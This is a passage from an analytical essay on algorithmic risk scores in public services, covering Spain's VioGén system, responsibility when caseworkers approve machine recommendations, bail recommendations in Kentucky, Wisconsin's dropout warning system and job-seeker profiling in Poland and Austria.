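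The interior ministry rejects much of the criticism. According to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it dismissed Eticas's work because it was based on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments. The ministry had refused to give Eticas access to the data. Its head of gender violence research, Juan José López-Ossorio, told the BBC that further violence becomes much less likely once a woman has reported a man and is under police protection.

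In January 2025 the ministry announced an updated system, VioGén 2. It abolished the lowest rating, which had classed some women as facing no appreciable risk, and required officers to enter more information. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports 106,992 active cases in November 2026. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) quotes a prosecutor in the national office for violence against women who called the new version a "good" tool. The ministry is now preparing another risk protocol, but it is in a caretaker role and will leave the next government to introduce it (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*).

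### Whoever sets the threshold

An officer who raises one woman's rating from low to medium decides one case. If the ministry moved the threshold so that one in twenty of the women now rated low became medium, the police would contact about 4,300 women twice as often, without an officer having considered any of them individually.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), drawing on Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. They start with the officials Lipsky studied, who meet citizens and use their own judgement. When computers arrive, these become "screen-level" officials, who still handle each case but follow the software's questions and options. In a "system-level" agency, the software issues ordinary decisions from start to finish, and the remaining staff design and maintain it, manage the process,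 or answer questions from the public. On this account, officials' discretion passes largely to the designers and lawyers who turn a statute into software.

An applicant for a student grant may not mind if review is a formality. If the law fixes the amount by age, income and course, a clerk's personal judgement mostly adds delay and inconsistency. Judgement matters more when the rule has to predict something as uncertain as whether a man will attack again. Somebody still has to choose between spreading protection thinly across more women and concentrating it on fewer, and part of that choice is now made when the cut-off is set. In Madrid, VioGén classed 132 of 12,851 active cases, about 1 percent, as high or extreme risk. A regional minister responded that the algorithms "don't work". He may be right, but a lower cut-off would help little without officers for the extra patrols and visits.

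When a threshold is set centrally, two women who give identical answers are treated alike at any station, and one correction improves every later decision. But a fault also affects every decision, and outsiders can examine it only if they know how the system works. López-Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén uses a simple algorithm that gives more weight to factors linked to repeat offending, but declined to disclose the formula. Secrecy may stop people from shaping their answers to get a particular level, but it also leaves officers unable to tell whether they are counting a worrying fact twice.

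Front-line staff keep some discretion because they often answer the questions that a tool uses to produce its result. In Catalonia, prison staff use the RisCanvi tool to rate prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending, and the ratings inform decisions about leave and parole. Some of its questions, such as whether a prisoner is impulsive, call for a professional opinion. When a psychologist accepts the result, it may therefore largely reflect her own opinion. She might also answer the questions with a result in mind, much as Boston's housing officials told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Neither kind of judgement would appear in a count of how often staff override the tool.

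### Losing the ability to disagree

Staff who have time and permission to overrule a system still need to know how to do the work without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then ask an operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. The operator gets little practice in running the plant by hand, yet needs more skill than the everyday work used to require, because she takes over only when something unusual has gone wrong.

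Bainbridge also saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their trade by running it themselves. Their replacements would not have had that training. The researchers who studied Allegheny County's faulty risk scores had the same worry about the county's hotline staff, who had learned to assess families before the tool existed. Fern Halper, an industry analyst quoted by TechTarget, makes a similar point about call centres, where juniors used to learn to handle hard calls by doing the routine work that AI now does.

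The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, in a smaller share of patients afterwards.

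This is what Bainbridge would have predicted, but the study was observational, so other changes between the two periods, such as in the patients or the workload, could explain part of the decline. The study also does not show that patients were worse off overall, since the software may find more adenomas than doctors lose the ability to find without it. The loss of skill matters most when the software is unavailable or when a doctor has to notice what it has missed.

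The finding applies only partly to decisions about people. Spotting a polyp takes quick visual attention, many times a day, and a laboratory can confirm what the doctor removed. A hotline worker listens, asks questions and pieces together a history, and may never learn whether she was right. Her skills might fade more slowly than a doctor's habit of scanning a screen, or they might fade unnoticed because her judgements aren't checked by anything like a laboratory test.

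Some decision-makers may also have less skill to lose than endoscopists, who are demonstrably good at finding adenomas. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study predicted worse than the algorithm did, so defendants might benefit if such judges stopped trusting their own predictions. Losing the ability to gather information would be more serious. Staff need to know which question will lead a frightened woman to mention that she was strangled, or which school secretary to ring about a child. A risk score cannot do this work for them, because the score depends on what they find out. An officer who has only ever asked VioGén's 35 questions may not realise that other questions are worth asking.

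## Who is responsible when a person approves a machine's recommendation?

An office can make it very hard to disagree with a system, but the decision is still recorded under the name of the employee who agreed. Suppose a county lets caseworkers order emergency placements, and a neighbour rings its child welfare hotline because a four-year-old keeps playing alone in the street. The caseworker sees a risk score of 19 out of 20 and sends the child to foster care. The score is wrong because the software has merged the mother's records with those of another woman of the same name, who lost custody of two children. Nine days later a lawyer notices that the two women have different dates of birth, but by then the mother has lost her job because she missed so many shifts.

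The caseworker made the decision, but several other people helped to bring it about.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The neighbour's account and the score; the other woman's date of birth was two clicks away | This decision |
| Manager | Two earlier complaints about merged records | How long staff had for each report, and whether anyone warned them |
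| Official who bought the tool | The vendor's estimate of one wrong merger in every 400 files | Whether to buy it, and on what conditions |
| Developer | How the software matches records and how often it fails | The matching rule, and whether the screen warns of a weak match |

All four are causally responsible, since the child would probably have stayed at home if any of them had acted differently.

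Moral responsibility also depends on what someone knew or should have found out, and what she could have done about it. The county handles 12,000 reports a year, so the official could have worked out that about 30 families a year would have the wrong records, though not which families. If there are 20 caseworkers, each will see one or two such files a year, with no sign that the records are wrong. The caseworker is still partly to blame if she had time to open the record before removing a child, but the official accepted a risk to far more families.

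Legal responsibility determines who must pay compensation or face a penalty, and it can fall on someone who did nothing morally wrong. An employer often has to pay for an employee's carelessness even if it trained her well. Professional responsibility concerns the standards of an occupation. A social work regulator might discipline the caseworker for failing to confirm the mother's identity, whether or not a court awards damages. The developer usually has no professional regulator.

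*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, criticises writers for often treating accountability as interchangeable with liability or transparency. The county could settle its liability by paying the mother and still not tell her why she lost her child for nine days.

### When nobody could have known

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines do not fit the usual rule that the manufacturer or operator is responsible for what a machine does. Matthias thought it wrong to hold them responsible for behaviour that neither can predict. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his claim as a matter of degree: the less people can control a technology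 or intervene in it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

The merged records case has no such gap, because the software followed a fixed rule and its developer knew roughly how often the rule failed. Many official risk scores also follow simple, fixed rules. The one Kentucky's bail judges used in 2011 added up points for yes-or-no answers.

The argument has more force if the error came from something the model learned. Suppose that after an update it began to give high scores to parents who had asked the county for help, because such parents have longer records, and that nobody intended or foresaw this. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that companies keep changing language-model systems after release, so the version a regulator inspects may not be the one in use a week later. An official who tested a tool may likewise know little about how it behaves three months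 later.

Even so, people can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out, as when a driver speeds through fog and hits someone. The county chose to rely on a model that could change, and it could have compared scores before and after each update. Matthias's responsibility gap remains when everyone has taken reasonable care and the score is still wrong for one family. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, but the mother would still have a strong claim to an explanation, a corrected record and compensation. The county can provide all of these without establishing who was at fault.

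### Blaming the nearest person

People may more often blame the wrong person than find no one to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator can take the blame for a failure in a system she barely controlled. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

Elish's main examples are industrial accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a jammed valve let cooling water drain away. Misleading information in the control room made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Part of the core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began but kept the reactor running. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, American news reports focused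 on the pilots' confusion. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, a fault Airbus had already recognised and begun to correct on other aircraft.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing about the malfunction, apart from patients' reports of pain. An operator seems more likely to be blamed when the news breaks quickly and she had some sign that something was wrong.

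Elish uses these few well-known accidents to illustrate an idea about public blame, not to measure how often it happens or who is legally liable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) discusses a wrongful arrest in Detroit that is closer to the caseworker's position. Police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

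Green regards the chief and the vendors as more responsible than the officers. He is right about who could have prevented the next wrongful arrest. But a detective who treats a match from such an unreliable system as proof has also done something seriously wrong, and the higher the known error rate, the worse it is. It would also be fair to criticise the caseworker if her screen had shown the mother's date of birth beside the other woman's and she had missed the difference. But she becomes a crumple zone if the county dismisses her, announces that it has dealt with the problem, and leaves the matching rule unchanged.

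### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* in response to a debate about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions for designing and running a system, intended to prevent responsibility gaps. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, people must always be able to trace an outcome to at least one human involved in design or operation.

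The county's tool fails on tracking. Everyone involved wanted to protect children from dangerous parents, but the score reflected another woman's past, and nothing the mother herself had done could have lowered it to the correct level.

On the usual reading, tracing requires that the person at the end of the trail understand the system and be able to influence it. The caseworker did not know how the software matched records and could not change the rule. The developer knew how it worked and could change it, so the tool arguably meets the condition, and would meet it even if no caseworker had approved the placement. Having a person approve each case may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency to have meaningful control over a system.

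That usefully corrects the habit of looking for control at the moment of approval. But the standard is low, because one traceable developer who has never heard of the family is enough to meet it. The two conditions also do not settle how to divide the blame between a developer who knew the error rate and an official who accepted it. They are probably more helpful before any harm occurs. If the county had tried to name an employee who understood the matching rule and could have it changed, it would have found nobody, and could have fixed that before switching the tool on.

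### Why following the advice is safer

People who expect blame try to avoid it, and a recommendation can help them. Albright (2025) studied this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges set bail over the phone, usually within minutes. A court officer could already tell them whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The method for calculating risk stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

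Albright assumes that judges care about damage to their reputations. In that simple model, a judge releases someone without money bail when

p × B < q × D

where p is the chance that the person will miss court or be rearrested if released, B is the damage to the judge if that happens, q is the chance that money bail would keep the person in jail, and D is the damage to the judge from having jailed them. Suppose p is 0.2, B is 10, q is 0.5 and D is 3. Release costs the judge 2 and money bail costs 1.5, so she requires money. If a recommendation to release lets her share the blame, B might fall to 7. Release then costs her only 1.4, and she grants it, although the defendant is exactly as risky as before.

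Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the new law, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before the law, so the change suggests that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk.

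Part of that increase may have come from the risk level itself, since the law also required judges to consider it and some had previously ignored it. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80 percent of cases, and adjusted for the rest. The recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the cut-off for high risk. This is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 percent, since only 16 percent of defendants just above the cut-off received such decisions. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could have recognised as low risk without the tool.

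This is good evidence that a recommendation can change a decision without changing anyone's view of the danger, but weaker evidence about why, because Albright observed what judges decided and not what they feared. Some may have thought that they ought to do what the legislature wanted. The Albright abstract published by the Minneapolis Federal Reserve more cautiously describes recommendations as "changing the cost of certain decisions". The effect on jails may also have been small. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that Kentucky's reform had little or no impact on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The lack of impact on incarceration could be consistent with Albright's findings if, for example, many of the people whom judges released without money bail would otherwise have paid bail and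 been released.

Fear of blame may explain the result, because a judge who follows the advice can say that the law recommended release, while a judge who departs from it has only her own judgement to point to. Albright gives anecdotes of both situations. Judges in New York often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, the Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. The Kentucky data cannot be used to test the second situation, because the law never recommended harsher treatment.

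A score of 19 gives the caseworker a strong incentive to remove the child. If she leaves the child at home and something terrible happens, an inquiry will report that she ignored the score, whereas if she removes the child needlessly, she can say that she followed it. Yet the Detroit detective followed the technology and his department still disciplined him. Following advice probably protects people only when someone more powerful has agreed to answer for it, which may explain why the detective was less protected than a Kentucky judge. Kentucky's legislature had publicly recommended release, so a judge could point to the statute. In Detroit, the chief condemned the investigation more than he praised the technology's role, and nobody above the officers accepted responsibility for the match.

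The incentive is not always harmful. Kentucky passed its law after the number of people in jail and prison had risen sharply, and protecting judges from blame for releasing people served the aim of reducing that number. Risk scores ran from 0 to 24, and the state recommended leniency for everyone below 14, which was about 90 percent of cases. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Whoever chose 14 shares responsibility for the releases that followed, including the ones that went badly.

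### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Green thinks governments have built this misplaced responsibility into policy. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and material on risk tools in American courts and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen emphasise that staff must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". According to Green, all these policies assume that people can catch a system's errors, but the evidence mostly contradicts this.

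Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the controversial tools, because a person makes the final decision. An agency can also avoid the restrictions by adding a reviewer who does very little. Some laws let people request human review after a decision, but people must first find out that they can, and by then the decision may already have harmed them.

Giving staff discretion does not solve the problem if they use it badly. Green cites experiments, including his own with Chen, and studies of judges who overrode recommendations to release people and jailed them instead. In London, police officers judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were.

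The policies that ask for "meaningful" oversight do not define it, but Green finds that they commonly expect reviewers to be free to disagree, to understand how the system works, and to weigh all the relevant information. Reviewers in most courts and agencies are already free to disagree. In some experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

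Green's larger objection is that a promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a tool that should never have been used. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required written warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so one that never does is pointless. He argues that if the court doubted the tool's quality, it should have examined the tool.

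He would make agencies justify a tool before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that the tool does not cross a moral "red line", suits the kind of decision it would be used for, and is reliable. It would also need experimental evidence that staff can oversee the tool and decide better with it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology. Until an agency proved otherwise, everyone would assume that human oversight did not work.

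In the invented county, the official would have had to publish the estimate of 30 wrong mergers a year and show how many of them caseworkers caught. That would put responsibility on the official, who had most of the knowledge. It would also have drawbacks. A slow approval process delays good tools as well as bad ones, and a council can still approve a bad tool by a large majority.

Some later evidence weakens Green's claim that human reviewers cannot do their job. In Dane County, judges made better bail decisions than the tool would have made alone, and the child protection workers in *Better Together?* seem to have used an algorithm to prevent injuries. But these results support his proposal, because they come from the kind of trial he wants agencies to run first. He also argues that even perfect oversight would be harmful if it helped to legitimise an unjust tool, such as police facial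 recognition. Experiments on reviewers cannot answer that objection, because it concerns whether the police should have the tool at all.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues draw on Green to argue against "humanwashing", which they compare to greenwashing, where a company exaggerates its care for the environment. Promoters of a humanwashed system mention the person involved in it to make it sound safe, without showing that she makes any difference. They add that the law can encourage this. A European proposal on liability for AI, since withdrawn, did not cover systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim that a human did.

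*Humanwashing* suggests looking for evidence that the person affects the decisions. That is the right test, because a claim that staff have discretion may be true even if they never use it. Allegheny County has insisted that its risk score does not "dictate" decisions and that supervisors have full discretion. Green quotes this as an example of officials using discretion to deflect criticism. But the county's workers did depart from the tool, often sensibly, as their handling of its faulty scores showed. Another county could publish the same sentence about staff who approve everything. *Humanwashing* contains no new data, so it cannot show how common such empty claims are.

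### Somebody to question

A person who approves decisions may be valuable even if she predicts no better than the tool. The mother can ask the caseworker what she saw, why she believed it and whether she opened the record. The caseworker can explain, admit a mistake and apologise, and a court can make her answer questions under oath. Elish criticises how people assign blame, but accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable because machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

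This is a good reason to put a name on the letter, but a name alone achieves little. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) whether a human's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. If the caseworker can say that the score was 19 but not why, the mother has someone to be angry with and no way to prove the county wrong. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that organisations using language models routinely lack a named, accountable person, a record of how the system produced its output, and a set process for correcting errors. The record of which files the software had merged would have helped the mother more than the name.

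The person who answers questions doesn't have to be the one who approved the decision. The caseworker may defend her mistake to protect her reputation. The family would get more help from an appeals officer who can see the underlying records, return the child and order the developer to correct the match. The caseworker should still explain what she did, since nobody else knows what she noticed or ignored. She will probably be more open if her managers also have to explain why they kept quiet about the two earlier complaints.

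## What do scores do to the judgement of mentors, teachers, counsellors and managers?

The caseworker in the merged records case made one decision, which an appeals officer could have reversed, but a college adviser may see a student for four years without making any decision that anyone could appeal. She recommends a module, asks whether money is tight, or rings when the student has missed two weeks of classes. If a score leads her to do a little less of this, the student gets no letter to contest and probably never finds out.

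Judges and recruiters mostly make selective decisions, which sort people by how they will probably behave. Advisers, teachers and mentors make developmental decisions, which aim to change a person's prospects, as do managers some of the time. A bail judge has done well if the people she releases are as safe as she predicted, whereas an adviser who learns that a student will probably drop out has done well if the student stays despite the prediction.

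The relationship is also part of the help. If a student thinks her adviser has given up on her, she may stop mentioning that she is behind, and the adviser then knows less than before the score arrived. Success is harder to define, too. A student who leaves to train as an electrician may be better off, but the college records her as a dropout.

### One score, three responses

Suppose a college's software gives Maya, a first-year nursing student, an 80 percent chance of dropping out. One adviser invites her in, learns that she works night shifts and sleeps through the early lectures, and finds her a later class and a small grant. A second wants to spare her a failure and steers her towards an easier degree in health studies. A third has 300 students and stops following up with her because he prefers to spend his time on those with better odds. The table shows invented results for 100 students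 like Maya under each adviser.

| Adviser's response | Students who drop out (of 100) | Distance from the predicted 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra support | 65 | 15 |
| An easier course | 60 | 20 |
| Less attention | 85 | 5 |

If the college checked only the accuracy of the predictions, it would conclude that the software worked best for the adviser who neglected his students. If it counted only graduates, it would favour health studies, the easier course, even though that degree would not qualify Maya as a nurse.

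All three advisers could defend what they did as a sensible reading of the same number. The number forecasts what will happen to Maya, whereas they needed to know what would help her:

benefit of help = chance of finishing with help − chance of finishing without it

If 20 of the 100 students would finish without extra support and 35 would finish with it, the benefit is 15 percentage points. A student with a 50 percent risk of dropping out might gain 25 points from the same support, or only 2. The third adviser is right that scarce time should go where it does the most good, but he can't work out where that is from a dropout score.

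### What teachers expect

A label can also be self-fulfilling. A teacher who expects little of a pupil may set her easier work and wait less patiently for her answers, and the pupil may notice and stop trying. In the best-known experiment on this idea, described in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress. They had actually picked the names at random. In the youngest classes, these pupils later gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates, but there was little sign of an effect among older children.

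Critics objected that the intelligence test was unreliable for such young children, and later experiments gave mixed results. Jussim and Harber reviewed the dispute in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005) and concluded that the effect is real but usually small, and that teachers' expectations predict results mainly because they are accurate. They thought the effect might be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups. It tended to be weaker when teachers knew the pupils before receiving the false information, presumably because they had already formed their own opinions.

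Unlike Rosenthal and Jacobson's invented test, a dropout score contains some real information, and it lowers expectations of some students, whereas the experiment only raised them. But the finding about familiarity suggests that a score will influence a teacher's opinion most if she sees it before she has met the student.

### Red, yellow and green in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils with each name marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). High school counsellors mainly used the predictions to decide which new ninth-graders (aged about 14) to look at first.

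*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using the records of about 215,000 students. The system drew on more than 40 facts about each student, including race, family income, test scores and the size of the school. Nearly 97 percent of the students marked green graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those marked yellow and just under 70 percent of those marked red. The colours were therefore informative, but a counsellor who took red to mean "this student will drop out" would have been wrong about more than two students in three.

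The percentages behind the colours were more misleading. Students generally graduated more often than DEWS predicted, and the size of the error differed by race. White students given about a 35 percent chance of graduating actually graduated about 80 percent of the time, as did non-white students given a chance closer to 60 percent. A school that offered tutoring to the students with the lowest predictions first would therefore reach white students before non-white students who were just as likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues could not establish whether this had widened existing gaps in graduation.

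To measure the effect of the label itself, the researchers compared students just above and just below a cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac had done with offenders in Virginia. The department added a margin of about 3 points to each prediction and marked the student red if the total was below 78.5 percent. A student with a 75 percent chance of graduating therefore got a red label, and one with a 76 percent chance got a yellow one.

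A red label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the label may have had no effect. A 5-point rise would be large, roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school with a below-average graduation rate and one near the top.

The result is mildly reassuring about self-fulfilling labels, because a large average harm would probably have shown up. But it applies only to students near the cut-off, whose predicted risk of not finishing was about one in four. A teacher might respond differently to a student with a risk of 80 percent. Even with an average gain, the label could have harmed some students while others gained more from extra help.

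We can't tell which of Maya's three advisers Wisconsin's counsellors most resembled. The department recommended, but did not require, that schools attend to red students first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response to DEWS, which ran from 2012 to 2023. The state therefore did not learn whether the students it predicted would need help received any.

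Other trials have been inconclusive. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which researchers randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failure. A similar two-year trial in 41 schools had much the same results. Both trials were too short to show whether more students graduated.

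### Noticing the quiet student

The best argument for these systems is that they can draw attention to people busy adults overlook. A quiet pupil may miss one lesson a week in each of five subjects. None of her five teachers thinks much of it, and a counsellor with hundreds of pupils mostly sees the ones who cause trouble or ask for help. Software that adds up the absences could alert somebody in October instead of May. It doesn't have to be complex. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* notes that a simple rule can trigger a warning when grades fall below a set level, though machine learning may find patterns that school leaders have missed.

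Colleges have adopted early warning systems even more widely than schools. Yang et al. (2024, *DMP_AI*) cite a 2014 estimate that 90 percent of four-year institutions in the United States had some form of early warning system. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) describes its own model as an imperfect first-level check that can indicate which students "need more careful examination." A model's accuracy figures don't show whether advisers then carry out that examination. There is much less evidence about what college advisers do with scores than about how well the scores predict.

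Perdomo and colleagues doubt that anyone needs individual scores to direct help. Wisconsin is so segregated that facts about a student's school and district predict dropping out almost as well as the full model does. Five schools account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. The state could send tutors and money to the schools where many students drop out, without scoring individual students. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be "a much more actionable way" of improving graduation rates. The researchers warn that the finding may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

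This is a persuasive argument about how a state should spend its money. It doesn't help a counsellor in one of those five schools decide which students to see, because all her students attend the same school. But the Wisconsin data also weaken the case for giving her individual scores. Within a school, test scores and the other recorded facts about students were only weakly related to whether they graduated. The red list may be good at distinguishing students in struggling schools from students in comfortable ones, but much worse at distinguishing between students within her school.

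Students may object to a high-risk label even if it brings them help. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin describe their shock at learning about DEWS in the second half of their junior year, after the state had used it for years. They felt it was wrong that their skin colour could contribute to the label. Race may improve a prediction, but a counsellor can't act on it in a meeting as she can on absences. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) goes further and argues that dropout prediction stigmatises students and reproduces injustice however accurate it is. This is a strong objection to putting a red mark beside a child's name, but a weaker one to a private reminder that a pupil has missed nine lessons, which any attentive teacher might pass on to a colleague.

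### Twenty-two answers in a Polish job centre

The opposing argument is that a score can replace listening. Poland's job centres, where managers discouraged advisers from changing the category the computer assigned, are an example of how this can affect conversations between advisers and jobseekers.

According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, staff interviewed each unemployed person using a computer program that gave every entry between 0 and 8 points. The total decided whether the person went into profile I, II or III. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, explains that the questions sounded open-ended, but the program accepted only preset answers. For the question about the main obstacle to returning to work, there were 22.

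Counsellors had to choose the listed answer that fitted best. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised them to hide the questionnaire and the list of answers from the unemployed person, because it feared that people would shape their replies to get a better result. Suppose a woman spends five minutes explaining that she could work if somebody looked after her father in the afternoons. The counsellor picks "care responsibilities" or "limited availability" from the list. The woman can't see which one, so she can't object that it leaves out her main point, that four hours of care a day would solve the problem.

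About 2 percent of unemployed people ended up in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be in profile III, where they were less likely to get help in practice. Counsellors kept the computer's category in 99.4 percent of cases.

The quality of the tool does not explain why staff accepted nearly all of its results. *Are the Algorithms Misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data about unemployed people were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied their statistical model. The designers had also adjusted the formula to fit their prior assumptions instead of their analyses. In the government's evaluation, 44 percent of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent thought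 the system should change.

Unemployed people had little chance to correct the result. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, recommended a right to appeal against the category. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The challenge succeeded, but it did not depend on whether anyone had listened to the woman with the sick father.

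### Austria's unused safeguards

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, designed a similar tool, AMAS, with more room for conversation. It estimated a job seeker's chance of finding work from ten kinds of facts, including age, sex, education, health and care responsibilities. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. The middle group was to get the most support. The low group could still use 90 to 95 percent of the measures on offer, but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

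This policy applies the reasoning of Maya's third adviser. It makes sense if training helps people in the middle most, but a forecast of who will find work doesn't establish that. Training might help a 52-year-old whose trade has disappeared far more than it helps a 30-year-old who would have found a job within a few months anyway.

Unlike Poland's counsellors, Austrian advisers were supposed to discuss the result with the job seeker and write down any disagreement. The AMS trained them to look for things AMAS did not cover, such as motivation, debts and housing problems. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. Offices tracked how often advisers made changes, so that managers could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the score.

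Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, before it was due to become compulsory the following January. It argued, among other things, that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the scores routinely. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, set that judgment aside. It held that the score could be effectively decisive even if an adviser had the final say, and sent the case back because the lower court had not established how much weight other information would carry.

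On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, finding that advisers' involvement was substantive and not merely formal. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, says the decision supports continued use of the tool, but the AMS no longer has it. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* carries a statement from the head of the AMS that it had been forced to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, had lost nearly all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros, and would not revive the tool.

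The ruling is therefore better evidence of good design than of good practice. AMAS never became compulsory nationwide, so nobody knows how advisers would have behaved after two years of short appointments. Polish counsellors also had the formal power to disagree, but they rarely used it. Austria's safeguards address several of the reasons for this, and it is a pity that the dispute ended without anyone testing whether the safeguards worked.

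### Feedback from a manager or a machine

Unlike most job counsellors, a manager may coach an employee in March and decide in November whether to promote her. If she needs help with presentations, she has good reason not to tell him, because he might remember it when he makes that decision. Software makes this worse if it stores notes from coaching sessions and later uses them to rank candidates, because even a remark the manager would have forgotten could then count against her.

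Companies also use AI to track employees' work, assess it and recommend improvements. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) separates two effects of this feedback on employees' performance. The "deployment effect" comes from the feedback itself, which may be better because the software can analyse more of an employee's work than a manager can. The "disclosure effect" comes from learning that AI produced the feedback. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to vary the source of the feedback and employees' beliefs about the source independently. Otherwise, the effects of good advice and of resentment towards the machine are measured together.

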